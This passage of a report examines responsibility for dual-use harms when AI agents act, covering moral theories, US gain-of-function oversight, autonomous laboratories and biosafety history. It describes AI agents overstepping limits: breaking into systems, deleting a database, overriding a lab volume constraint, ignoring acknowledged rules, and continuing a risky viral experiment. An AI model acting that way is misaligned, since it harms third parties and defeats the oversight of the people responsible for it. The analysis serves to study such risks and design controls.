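This definition would miss the retailer's AI agent, because no group intends the break-in and a stolen price list is not a weapon. Other definitions also assume a wrongdoer. The UK Parliament briefing note *The Dual-Use Dilemma* (2009) defines misuse as "any unethical intended use of science". A more recent article on Latin America, *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research*, describes the people who repurpose research as individuals, political or religious groups, or governments.

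Douglas's definition leaves more room for cases in which no human intends harm, because it depends on the risk of bad use and does not mention anyone's intentions. A developer who gives an AI agent dangerous knowledge could face the dilemma as he defines it, provided that the agent's actions count as using that knowledge.

Allen Buchanan and Maureen Kelley also object to the dilemma frame, because it considers too few values. In *Biodefence and the production of knowledge* (2013), they argue that American policy debates after the 2001 attacks narrowed to how to keep science open without helping terrorists. They would also weigh public health, the protection of research subjects and limits on government power, among other values. In *Biodefense and dual-use research* (2013), Selgelid responds to their complaint that the debate seeks to balance "only two dominant values", biosecurity and open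 science. King, in *Commentary on ‘Biodefence and the production of knowledge’*, praises their critique of American biodefence institutions but says they misrepresent the existing scholarship.

Even if King is right about the scholarship, the longer list is better suited to unintended harm. A leak or a runaway experiment harms public health whether or not a terrorist is involved, so Buchanan and Kelley's approach would count that harm without requiring a wrongdoer, though it would not settle who should be held responsible.

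### Why another person's choice reduces responsibility

The case for giving the scientist a smaller share of the blame has four premises.

1. People answer for harm that they could reasonably foresee and helped to bring about, even if they did not want it.
2. The scientist could foresee that someone might misuse her results.
3. The misuse happens only if another person freely chooses it.
4. A free choice to do harm transfers some or all of the responsibility to the person who makes it.

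It follows that the scientist is less responsible than she would be if the same harm had resulted directly from her work.

Some philosophers reject the first premise. John Mackie's "straight rule" makes people responsible only for what they do intentionally. In a chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), Forge replies with the example of a physicist who works on reprocessing spent nuclear fuel. She wants to make fuel rods and dispose of waste, but she knows the same process yields material for bombs, and it would be odd if her lack of interest in bombs excused her. Forge also holds scientists responsible for what they should have foreseen. A lifeguard who fails to notice a drowning toddler is to blame, though another swimmer may not be, because watching the pool is the lifeguard's job. Forge argues that scientists have a comparable role because their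 work affects so many people.

The second premise needs a limit, since a scientist with enough imagination could foresee almost any harm. In 2008, the Swedish bioethicist Frida Kuhlau and her colleagues proposed one under the heading of due care. They argued that scientists must prevent a harm only if doing so is within their professional responsibility and ability, the harm is reasonably foreseeable and outweighs the benefits, and there is no easier way to prevent it. By this test, scientists have no duty to stop bioterrorism in general. In her later thesis, Kuhlau argued that researchers should still consider the possible bad consequences of their work, report activities of concern and occasionally limit what they publish, according to a summary by the Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics.

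The best-known defence of the fourth premise comes from H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, two legal philosophers at Oxford, in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They hold that a free, deliberate and informed human act normally breaks the chain of causation between an earlier act and the harm. If a man throws a lighted cigarette into roadside bracken and an ordinary breeze carries the flames into a forest, he caused the forest fire. But if the flames were about to die out and a stranger deliberately poured petrol on them, the stranger caused it.

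They allow exceptions where the earlier person's job was to guard against the later one. In *Stansbie v. Troman* (1948), a decorator left a client's house unlocked while he went to buy wallpaper, and a thief walked in and stole jewellery. An English court made the decorator pay, although the thief had acted freely.

Miller defends a weaker version of the premise in his chapter of the same book. He starts from a "no means to harm" principle, under which people should not foreseeably give others the means to intentionally do great harm. The principle has exceptions, such as governments arming the police. Someone who breaks it has diminished responsibility if another person directly causes the harm, but that responsibility may still be considerable. It may disappear if the harm is improbable, far in the future and dependent on many other people's choices.

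Another person's choice can thus help the scientist in two ways that are easy to confuse. It makes the harm less certain, because the terrorist may never turn up, and it gives her someone to share the blame with if he does. An old chemical tank that may or may not leak also makes harm uncertain, but it cannot share the blame because it is not a responsible agent.

### Double effect

The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's defence of killing in self-defence, explains when someone may knowingly cause a harm that it would be wrong to intend. Suzanne Uniacke's chapter sets out four conditions. The act itself must be good or neutral, the person must not intend the bad effect, the good effect must not come about through the bad one, and the good must be important enough to compensate for the bad. For example, a driver whose brakes have failed may swerve away from several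 children even though she will probably hit a pedestrian. She does not need to hit him to save the children, and she would be glad if he jumped clear.

Uniacke doubts that dual-use dilemmas are typical cases of double effect. The harm the driver causes is direct and nearly certain, whereas the harm from the scientist's work depends on what somebody else does and is hard to estimate. A closer comparison is a bartender who knows that, however careful he is, he will one day serve a customer who drives home drunk and injures someone.

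Uniacke holds the bartender responsible for the injury if he can reasonably foresee it and provides the means or opportunity for it. This responsibility requires him to consider the injury before taking the job and to be ready to justify his choice afterwards. Because he helps make the injury possible, he also has a stronger duty to prevent it than a passer-by would. Double effect may permit him to take the job, but it does not release him from these obligations.

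The third condition causes an unexpected problem for operators of AI agents. Misuse by terrorists usually satisfies it, because an infectious contraceptive for mice works no better if someone uses the research to harm people. But when the retailer's AI agent breaks into a competitor's system to collect prices, the break-in is how the retailer gets them. A retailer that foresaw this could not treat the break-in as a side effect, even if it would have preferred a lawful method. The clinic whose agent deletes the appointments database gains nothing from the loss, so it has a better claim to the doctrine's protection, though it would still have to show that the convenience justified the risk.

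### An AI agent in the wrongdoer's place

Hart and Honoré's rule covers free, deliberate and informed acts by human beings. It excludes acts done under duress or by mistake, and acts by children too young to understand what they are doing. For example, an adult who gives matches to a toddler cannot blame the toddler for the fire.

An AI agent's act can look deliberate and informed. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, wrote that its target was real and kept going. But it is much less clear that current AI agents act freely in the sense that would make a person blameworthy. If they lack that freedom, they are more like the breeze or the toddler than the stranger with the petrol. The third premise is then false, and the developer and the operator are fully responsible for whatever they could foresee.

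In a footnote, Uniacke considers a variation on the brake failure in which a passer-by jostles the pedestrian into the car's path. A malicious push may be a primary cause of the collision, while one that resulted from a crowded pavement may be just part of the circumstances in which the driver swerved. An AI agent incapable of malice would probably also be part of the circumstances.

Removing the wrongdoer also changes what scientists and developers can be accused of. Ehni (2008), in *Dual use and the ethical responsibility of scientists*, examines whether scientists are complicit when criminals exploit their work. But complicity requires that someone else do wrong. If an AI agent is incapable of wrongdoing, its developer cannot be an accomplice, so a critic would have to accuse the developer of causing the harm, which is usually the more serious accusation.

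The developer also has more control over the agent than a microbiologist has over a terrorist. The developer can test and retrain the agent, and the operator can cut off its internet access. Under Kuhlau and her colleagues' criteria, the developer would therefore have greater obligations, since it can prevent the harm and there may be no easier way to do so. Under Miller and Selgelid's scheme, the people who test the agent, rather than security analysts, would estimate how likely the harmful act is.

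If an outsider hijacks the agent, there is again a human wrongdoer. The outsider uses the agent much as a burglar might send a child through a window, and the agent's lack of freedom does not reduce the outsider's guilt. The operator, like the scientist, can then claim reduced responsibility, unless it had a duty to keep intruders out, as the decorator did.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, who introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, thought learning machines would leave nobody to blame. Traditionally, a manufacturer or operator is responsible for a machine because they understand and can control it. A system that learns may change its behaviour through experience, in ways the manufacturer did not program and the operator cannot predict. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody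 is responsible.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in "Killer Robots" (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers might have warned that the system could choose the wrong targets, and the commanding officer could not control its choice. Sparrow thought it would be unfair to blame them for a decision they did not make. He thought blaming the machine made no sense either, because it cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Since a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths, he thought it would be wrong to use such weapons.

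Matthias disputes the second premise rather than the fourth. His manufacturer escapes blame because it could not have known, not because a free agent intervened. Forge's lifeguard example is a good reply, because someone whose job is to watch the pool can't be excused for not knowing what is happening in it. A developer that sells an unpredictable system at least knows that it cannot predict what the system will do.

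The argument also depends on how precisely someone has to foresee the harm. A dog owner who knows that her dog bites can be responsible for the next bite without knowing who the victim will be. If foreseeing the general kind of harm is enough, the gap shrinks to harms that are a real surprise, and break-ins during hacking tests no longer are.

Sparrow's argument depends on the AI agent being independent enough to displace its makers' responsibility but unable to bear any itself. He compares it to child soldiers, whom commanders cannot fully control and who are not fully responsible either. But many people would blame the commander all the more for using children. Hart and Honoré would at least agree that a young child's act does not break the causal chain, because their conditions for breaking it are close to the conditions for blaming someone. An AI agent that meets the conditions for breaking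 the chain therefore probably meets many of the conditions for blame. If it meets neither set, its makers keep whatever responsibility they had.

A gap might also open because too many people are involved, as in the earlier example of the plane ticket to Japan, where four parties could each blame the other three. Miller's account of collective responsibility offers a partial answer. If five men each stab a sixth, he holds all five fully responsible for the death, even if no single wound was necessary or sufficient for it. People who act together can also be jointly responsible for foreseeable results they did not want. A developer and a customer who design an agent's task together might qualify, but it would be a stretch to say that an airline acts together with everyone who books through its website.

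### Whether a gap would matter

In a 2021 article, Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He argues that holding someone responsible is a flexible practice that takes several forms and can extend to new kinds of entity. People demand reasons, express blame, impose penalties and correct behaviour, and some of these responses could apply to a machine. A developer can retrain an agent after a break-in, but the victim may want an apology from someone who could have acted better, and retraining won't provide that.

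Peter Königs argued in 2022 that believers in responsibility gaps have not shown clearly when one arises, or why it would be bad. He disputes the claims that gaps would have harmful consequences and that they would make autonomous weapons unjust. No-fault liability partly supports his view on consequences, since victims could be paid even if nobody deserved blame.

John Danaher suggests that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, and the person who has to choose may carry the guilt for years. A hospital short of ventilators might sensibly let a machine decide who gets one, partly to spare the staff that guilt. His argument hardly applies to the retailer, who faced no tragic choice and only wanted a price list. If it covered routine commercial tasks, companies could use AI agents to avoid blame for risks they took for profit.

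### The same harm from a criminal and from an AI agent

A simplified case makes it easier to compare these views. A company sells software that finds security flaws in hospital networks. The company expects that fixing these flaws will save 50 patients from harm over the product's life. It also knows of a 2 per cent chance that the software will lead to a hospital's appointment system failing for a day, harming ten patients.

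In one version, staff operate the software by hand, and a criminal might buy a copy and use it to shut down a hospital for ransom. In the other, the software is an AI agent. While testing one hospital, it might break into a second to find a useful password and crash the second hospital's system. The company intends neither harm and has put no safeguards in place.

| View | Criminal | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
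| Expected value | Sell the software | Sell the software |
| Hart and Honoré | The criminal caused the harm, unless the company had a duty to guard against him | The agent's act does not break the chain back to the people who built and used it |
| Miller | The company has diminished responsibility | No other responsible agent diminishes it |
| Uniacke | The company must answer for the harm and try to prevent it | The same, with a more direct link to the harm |
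| Kuhlau and colleagues | Vet buyers and report suspicious ones | Test the agent and restrict its access |
| Matthias and Sparrow | The criminal is responsible | Possibly nobody is |

Under the expected-value approach that Douglas describes, the decision-maker multiplies the value of each possible outcome of a choice by its probability, adds up the results and selects the choice with the highest total. In both versions, the expected harm is 0.02 × 10, or 0.2 patients, against 50 patients saved. A precaution that halved the risk would save another 0.1 patients in either version. Douglas notes that the calculation could give extra weight to intended outcomes, but this would make no difference here because the company intends neither harm.

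The doctrine of double effect might also separate the versions. The criminal's attack does nothing for the company's honest customers, but the AI agent breaks into the second hospital to finish its work for the first. The break-in is therefore a means to the benefit, although the crash that harms the patients is not. Someone who considers unauthorised entry wrong in itself could forbid selling the AI agent but permit selling the manual version, even if the numbers were identical.

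On most of the responsibility views, the company is more to blame in the AI version, which is the opposite of what the phrase "responsibility gap" suggests. Matthias and Sparrow are the exceptions, but the facts of the example weaken their case. The company knew the probability and sold the agent anyway, so it cannot plead that the machine was unpredictable in the sense their arguments require.

A responsibility gap becomes more plausible if the company had tested the agent properly and found no sign that it would leave the first hospital's network. Patients in the manual version could still blame the criminal, however careful the company had been. In the AI version, there would be no human criminal, and the company would have a good excuse. Some philosophers would call that a responsibility gap, while others would call it the kind of accident that has always happened without anyone being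 to blame.

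## The principal investigator when AI agents run the experiments

Research funders try to settle who is responsible before anything goes wrong. Each grant has a principal investigator, the senior scientist who applies for the money and answers for the work. This assumes that she knows what her laboratory is doing, which is realistic if she plans the experiments and her students carry them out, but less so if an AI agent chooses each experiment from the results of the last one and robots carry it out overnight.

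### From the 2024 policy to the 2026 policy

*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* traces the American rules on enhanced pathogens to publications in 2012, which described how scientists had made a deadly but poorly transmissible human pathogen spread more easily. Several policies followed, and the one before the current policy, the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

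Virginia Tech's *Research Categories applicable to the U.S. Government Policy for Oversight* describes the first of the policy's two categories. A project belonged there if it used a listed microbe or toxin and someone could reasonably anticipate one of the listed outcomes, or if such an outcome occurred anyway. The scientist had to flag the project in the proposal, and the funding agency then decided whether it belonged.

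The day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump issued an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), in which he blamed the previous administration for insufficient oversight. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the order gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 120 days to revise or replace the policy. Lathrop GPM's *Trump Executive Order Restricts Funding for Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* reports that agencies had to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready.

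The replacement policy came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late, and is still coming into force. Agencies had until 17 November to issue guidance to research institutions, which have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review committees. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and committees are in place. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that infectious disease experts fear the restrictions could weaken preparedness for future outbreaks.

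### Who has to notice what

The U.S. Government policy prohibits dangerous gain-of-function research and has a second category for potentially dangerous work, which may go ahead after review. If the investigator thinks her project may be in either category, she and a committee at her institution analyse its risks and benefits before she submits the proposal. The committee has at least five members who know the science.

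If the agency is interested, the investigator and the committee write a fuller assessment and a plan for keeping the work out of the prohibited category. An independent federal body then makes a recommendation, within 90 days if possible. The agency decides whether to fund the work, and it can withdraw the funding later. The federal body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which investigators reported no such risk.

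This system needs a person who understands the work at four moments: when the project is first classified, when an unexpected result appears, when someone has to report it, and when someone has to decide to stop. Classifying a project became harder in 2026. Under the old policy, an assistant could at least compare a microbe with a list. The new policy covers any microbe, and research counts as potentially dangerous if relevant experts would expect a dangerous outcome "with a non-trivial likelihood". They may ignore results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. But if an AI agent chooses the experiments, the experts would have to consider everything the agent might try as well as the plan in the proposal.

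The investigator must keep evaluating the project after the grant begins. If the work becomes potentially dangerous, she should halt it, analyse the risk with the committee and tell the agency. If it may have become prohibited research, she must halt it immediately and notify the committee, a designated official at her institution and the agency within 24 hours.

A false attestation can lead to loss of funding and, Mondaq warns, to liability under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government. The Act treats reckless disregard and deliberate ignorance of the truth as knowledge, much as the export rules treat self-blinding. An investigator who vouched for a project without finding out what her AI agent could do might therefore be taking a legal risk as well as a scientific one.

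Yet the policy does not clearly cover the AI agent. The investigator must name the project's key personnel, report changes to them and make sure laboratory staff are properly trained. Key personnel are "individuals" who contribute substantially to the work, which presumably means people. She could apparently let an AI agent choose experiments in place of a postdoctoral researcher without telling the agency, as long as the research aims and the human team stayed the same.

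Britain gives more of the responsibility to the employer. The Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014 apply to laboratories that genetically modify microbes, regardless of who pays for the work. The American policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow equivalent procedures. Under the British regulations, the university or company must assess the risk and take advice from a safety committee. It needs official consent before it starts work in the two most hazardous of four classes, and it must review the assessment if the work changes significantly. Inspectors can order dangerous work to stop. This system depends less on one scientist's signature, but somebody still has to notice that the work has changed.

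### What GPT-5 decided in Ginkgo's laboratory

In OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks' protein project, GPT-5 made many of the decisions that a junior scientist would normally make. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that GPT-5 designed experiments for plates with 384 wells. Each plate held four copies each of 78 mixtures, plus controls. Robots in Boston filled the plates, incubated them and measured the protein. GPT-5 then interpreted the results, wrote notebook entries and designed the next batch. The six rounds took six months and used 480 plates.

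Before each design ran, software checked it against a template that fixed the layout, controls, available ingredients and permitted volumes. Enough designs failed that the team asked GPT-5 for twice as many as it needed. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) explains that the check ensured the robots could physically carry out each experiment. An experiment that robots can carry out may still be dangerous, although this one, which made a standard fluorescent protein without living cells, carried little obvious danger.

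Two flawed plates passed the check, and the team discovered them only after the robots had run them. On one, GPT-5 had tried to override the required volume of a buffer to make room for other ingredients, which pushed the total above the limit. The team then tightened the check. On the other, a unit conversion error left every well with only glucose and ribose, so no protein appeared. Two out of 480 is a low error rate, and neither error hurt anyone, but the first shows that a fixed limit works only if the software enforces it correctly.

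In the first three rounds, another language model acted as "principal investigator" and scored the designs. Smith and colleagues could not establish that higher-scoring designs were better. The best mixtures came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, and costs also fell in two later rounds without scoring.

People still decided how far the experiments could go. They chose the goal and the test protein, and Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions for the robots. GPT-5 proposed more than 20 new ingredients, but people decided which to buy. When GPT-5 recorded in its notebook that identical mixtures were giving very different results, staff tested the liquids by hand and changed several. They also improved the DNA and the cell extract between rounds.

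Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, had more influence over what to study. Its developers asked it for treatments for the dry form of age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. *Robin* (2025) reports that the system proposed a class of drugs already suggested for other eye diseases and, over repeated rounds of laboratory tests, identified ripasudil as the most effective compound tested. Robin formed the hypotheses and analysed the data, but scientists did all the laboratory work.

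### What Kirgis and colleagues found about judgement

An AI agent that can run experiments may still be poor at judging what the results mean. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, examined this in computer science, where experiments require no laboratory work. They gave the central question from each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results.

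The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in three times, to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, to extend the deadline by a day and to ask for clearer writing. But the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests and had drawn conclusions their evidence did not support.

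Two of the findings bear directly on an investigator's duties. The agents acknowledged explicit rules early in the project and later ignored them. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five, and both papers exceeded the page limit. The agents also made poor use of criticism. An AI reviewer rejected every draft over fifteen rounds and identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats, and neither started over.

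There were only two papers, and the graders knew they were reading an AI system's work. Some members of the core team were publicly sceptical that AI research would soon automate itself. However, the agents failed in similar ways when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents reported negative results honestly, which matters to an investigator who relies on their reports.

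In biology, AI agents also face physical problems. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity*, a position paper for a 2026 machine learning conference, argues that agents are increasingly good at planning long projects and directing robots but still struggle with open-ended troubleshooting and ambiguous physical feedback. Such feedback is often the first sign of an unexpected result in a biology laboratory.

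### Two hundred experiments overnight

Suppose a university laboratory has a federal grant to turn a mild tobacco virus into a carrier for medicines. The investigator asks an AI agent to find versions that carry a larger dose. The agent may change one part of the virus's outer coat, and robots test each version on tobacco cells and, for comparison, on potato cells. Virologists would have considered these changes highly unlikely to produce a virus that infects potatoes, so the investigator correctly attested that the project was in neither category.

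The robots finish 20 experiments an hour. After several hours without progress, the agent starts changing a different part of the coat. Version 140 infects the potato cells. Altering which hosts a virus can infect is one of the seven outcomes the policy lists, and a new potato disease could do serious economic damage. The agent records the infection as a sign of a robust virus and builds on version 140 in later experiments.

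| Time | What happens | Who has which duty |
|---|---|---|
| Before the grant | The investigator classifies the project | She attests; the university certifies; the agency reviews |
| Monday, 8 p.m. | She starts the run and goes home | She must keep evaluating the work |
| Tuesday, 3 a.m. | Version 140 infects potato cells | She must halt the work, but does not know it |
| Tuesday, 6 a.m. | The last of 60 further experiments ends | The same |
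| Tuesday, 9 a.m. | She reads a summary that ranks the versions by dose | She must evaluate the results, arguably beyond the summary |
| Thursday, 2 p.m. | She finds the potato result in the raw data | She must stop any remaining work and notify the committee, the university's official and the agency |

The policy does not make clear when the 24 hours begin. If they begin with the result, her deadline passed at 3 a.m. on Wednesday, before she knew there was anything to report. If they begin when she discovered it, she has until 2 p.m. on Friday. The second reading is more sensible, but she can still lose funding for failing to recognise the result. The agency would have to decide whether a competent investigator would have looked at the raw data on Tuesday.

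Nobody else was in a better position to act. The university had to evaluate all its ongoing research but had no reason to examine individual results from a project outside both categories. The agency was waiting to hear from the investigator. The AI agent had the information at 3 a.m. and could have stopped the robots, but the policy gives it no duties.

The best time to intervene was before experiment 140, when the agent began changing another part of the virus's coat. An expert who saw the new plan might have seen a non-trivial chance that the virus would infect a wider range of hosts, which would have made the work potentially dangerous. In that case, the investigator should have stopped the work before the potato virus existed. A student who wanted to make the same change would probably have mentioned it to her first.

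### Fixed limits and automatic stops

The investigator could have prevented the change by setting limits in advance. The committee would approve a range of experiments, and software would reject any design outside it, much as Ginkgo's template rejected unavailable ingredients. Her original attestation would also mean more, because she would be vouching for a known range of experiments rather than for anything the agent might later propose.

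Kirgis and colleagues' results suggest that such limits belong in the software that controls the robots. If the investigator had only written "change this part of the coat" in the agent's instructions, the agent might have followed the rule for the first hundred experiments and then ignored it. The software should also run where the agent cannot edit it. Ginkgo's case shows that even then someone has to look for designs that pass the check in an unintended way.

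Limits on designs cannot prevent surprises from permitted experiments. If an approved change had unexpectedly let the virus infect potatoes, only the result would have revealed it. If potato cells showed signs of infection, an automatic stop could pause the robots and lock away the samples until a person had examined the data. That would satisfy the duty to halt even at 3 a.m. and work better than an AI reviewer whose criticism the agent could ignore.

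An alert alone would achieve less. Berkeley's A-Lab, where robots and an AI agent look for new materials, sends an e-mail and a Slack message when something goes wrong. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes how a graduate student woken by the alert can log in from bed, check the cameras and try to fix the problem. But experiment 140 would not have triggered an alert, because the robots did exactly what they were supposed to do. And if the student slept through an alert, the experiments would carry on.

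Automatic stops can also interrupt harmless experiments. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026), a preprint, lists contamination, sample mix-ups and unnoticed failures among the problems of automated biology. Any of these could make harmless potato cells look infected or hide a real infection. If each experiment had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, a run of 200 would have about an 87 per cent chance of at least one. If the chance per experiment were 0.1 per cent, the chance for the run would fall to about 18 per cent. A laboratory that lost most of its nights to false alarms would be tempted to loosen the rule or switch it off.

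### Checks by suppliers and cloud laboratories

A supplier outside the university could catch what the investigator missed. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* describes a White House framework for screening purchases of synthetic DNA and of the benchtop machines that make it. The framework set requirements for federally funded researchers who buy either, but the 2025 order also directed OSTP to revise or replace it.

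Screening would help little in the tobacco case, because the new coat would resemble a mild virus and the university would be a reputable customer. If the laboratory had its own benchtop machine, it could make the DNA without placing an order, so the screening would have to happen inside the machine.

Laboratories that run experiments for remote customers see much more. A company like Ginkgo receives the full design of each plate and gets the results before the customer does. It could set its own limits and refuse any customer's design that falls outside them, and a customer's AI agent could not easily change those limits. But the framework's screening covers purchases of DNA and equipment, not experiments performed for customers. The provider may also know little about the purpose of the work, and customers who want to protect their ideas have reason not to disclose it. An agent could also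 divide a project among several providers so that none of them saw the critical step.

### A named person for each run

A funder could require a named person to approve each run and take responsibility for it. It would then be clear who was in charge of an overnight run, even if the investigator was travelling and the student who loaded the robots thought someone else was watching.

Putting a person's name on a form doesn't enable them to control the experiments. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the person absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system and its makers. In her examples, including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, people blamed human operators for failures over which the operators had only limited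 control. A graduate student who signed for 200 experiments and then went to bed would be easy to blame in the same way.

The objection is strongest against approving every experiment while the robots are running. At 20 experiments an hour, the student would have to assess one every three minutes all night. Approving experiments in batches is more realistic. The 480 plates in the Ginkgo project averaged fewer than three a day, although they arrived unevenly, with 146 in the first round. A biologist could read three plate designs a day with some care, and would have a fair chance of noticing that the AI agent had started on something new.

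Some scientists want people to be even less involved in experiments. Cong, a researcher quoted by the biotechnology magazine GEN, compares AI in laboratories to self-driving cars and would "elevate humans to setting destinations". AI agents would handle routine execution, with guardrails around certain actions, such as editing a human gene. A university laboratory might then consist of little more than a principal investigator and trainees. The comparison works for tasks with a clear goal. In the tobacco example, however, the danger came from the steps the agent took while still pursuing its original goal of finding a virus that carried a larger dose.

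Naming one person as responsible is fairer if the responsibility covers decisions that person can make. The investigator can choose the limits before the run, decide which results should stop the robots, and set aside time to read the raw data. She needs the authority to cancel a run even when a paper is due. Her university would have to share the responsibility if it gave her robots she could not stop from home, or more runs than she could review.

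Even a careful investigator could miss a result that nobody thought to test for. If the robots had never used potato cells, version 140 would have sat in a freezer under an ordinary label. Under the policy, a failure to recognise such research "may" lead to penalties, so the funding agency can excuse her, but the policy does not specify how much checking would be enough.

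## Biosafety and biosecurity as a model for AI

Laboratories use biosafety measures to prevent accidents and biosecurity measures to prevent theft and other deliberate misuse. A mislabelled potato virus in a university freezer calls for both, because a student might spill it or a thief might take it without anyone noticing. Many institutions run both through the same officer and committee, so laboratories have long experience of controlling a danger without first deciding whether the harm will be deliberate.

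### How the World Health Organization defines the terms

The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes separate guidance on biosafety and biosecurity. Its *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) defines biosafety as containment that prevents unintentional exposure or release. Biosafety tools include cabinets that filter the air, protective clothing, training and incident reports. Every laboratory has to meet core requirements. Riskier work needs heightened control measures, and work that could cause a catastrophe needs maximum containment.

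Earlier editions of WHO's Laboratory Biosafety Manual sorted microbes into risk groups and laboratories into biosafety levels. WHO moved away from this system because readers assumed that the microbe alone determined the biosafety level. The risk also depends on the procedure and on how competent the staff are. A review of recent laboratory infections attributed most of them to human factors.

WHO's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) covers how to protect biological material, technology and information. The measures include locks, guards, passwords, inventories, and checks on employees' criminal records, finances and drug use.

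WHO's 2024 definition of biosecurity includes "intentional or accidental" unauthorised access, loss and release. But WHO also says in the same document that biosecurity addresses risks other than accidental exposure or release, so it does not consistently use intent to separate biosecurity from biosafety. Its definition of misuse does not require a bad motive, only an illegitimate or inappropriate use that departs from protocols, agreements or codes of conduct.

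The clearer difference is that a biosafety officer starts with the microbe and asks how it could reach people, while a biosecurity officer starts with a person and asks how they could get access to the microbe. Because that person's intentions are hard to assess, WHO accepts that a biosecurity assessment may disregard likelihood and look mainly at the consequences. The same approach could be useful for a new AI system, since nobody yet has reliable figures for how often it misbehaves.

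### When safety and security conflict

A locked laboratory door keeps out both thieves and visitors who might infect themselves. An accurate inventory helps staff handle a microbe correctly and notice if a vial is missing.

Other biosafety and biosecurity measures conflict. A fire crew would want to know which freezer contains plague bacteria, but WHO advises laboratories to treat the inventory of their most dangerous material as sensitive and show it to only a few people. A public register of research lets neighbours learn about work nearby, but a thief might use it too. After an accident, security rules may prevent a laboratory from publishing what it learned. WHO advises weighing such priorities and planning for them in advance, including when site security should come before containment.

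Reporting can also bring biosafety and biosecurity into conflict. Biosafety depends on people admitting their own mistakes, while biosecurity also depends on them reporting worrying behaviour by colleagues. WHO recommends anonymous and no-fault reporting of such concerns. It also says anyone accused should have a chance to reply, because an employee with a grudge could abuse the system. A worker who expects a security investigation may still not report a broken vial.

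### The Sverdlovsk release of 1979

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million. Officials blamed contaminated meat, but Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) reached a different conclusion in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* after visiting the city in 1992 and 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers relied on gravestones, pathologists' notes, interviews with families and a list of the dead that the Russian government had used to pay compensation.

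Meselson and colleagues mapped where 66 of the patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty were in a narrow zone, about four kilometres long, running from a military microbiology facility to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The wind had blown in that direction for most of 2 April, before anyone fell ill, and rarely did so for the rest of the month. They concluded that the facility had released a cloud of anthrax spores. A former deputy head of the civilian part of the Soviet biological weapons programme told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter.

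The release was therefore a failure of biosafety, but it happened inside a weapons programme that the Biological Weapons Convention prohibited. A vaccine laboratory could have made the same mistake, and a working filter would have protected the city in either case. The accident also did not prove what the facility was for. Meselson estimated that less than a gram of spores had escaped, which could conceivably have come from permitted research. According to the National Security Archive, American intelligence analysts looked again at satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks. These were evidence of a serious accident but not of the facility's purpose.

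Secrecy probably made the outbreak deadlier. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* reports that the military kept what had happened even from the local health authorities, who might have saved more lives if they had known. The case records support this. Meselson and colleagues date the first symptoms of 50 of the people who died, and 39 of them fell ill a week or more after 2 April. A prompt warning would have left time to give many of them antibiotics. Instead, some of the effort went into disinfecting kitchens and burning uninspected meat at checkpoints.

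### The anthrax letters of 2001

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. According to the Justice Department, the letters killed five people and sickened 17. The department attributed them to Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him.

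The case never went to trial. Harvard National Security Journal's *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation* (2010) quotes the official summary's statement that by 2007 investigators had traced the spores to a single batch that Ivins had created and maintained. The National Academies reviewed the science and noted that the link between the letters and his flask was difficult to quantify. Their 2011 report concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

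If the attribution is right, laboratory containment did not fail. Ivins had a legitimate job, access to the spores and the skill to prepare them. An inventory would have helped little, because a thief can take a speck of bacteria and grow more. WHO acknowledges that living agents are hard to quantify for this reason, and that measuring them can create risks.

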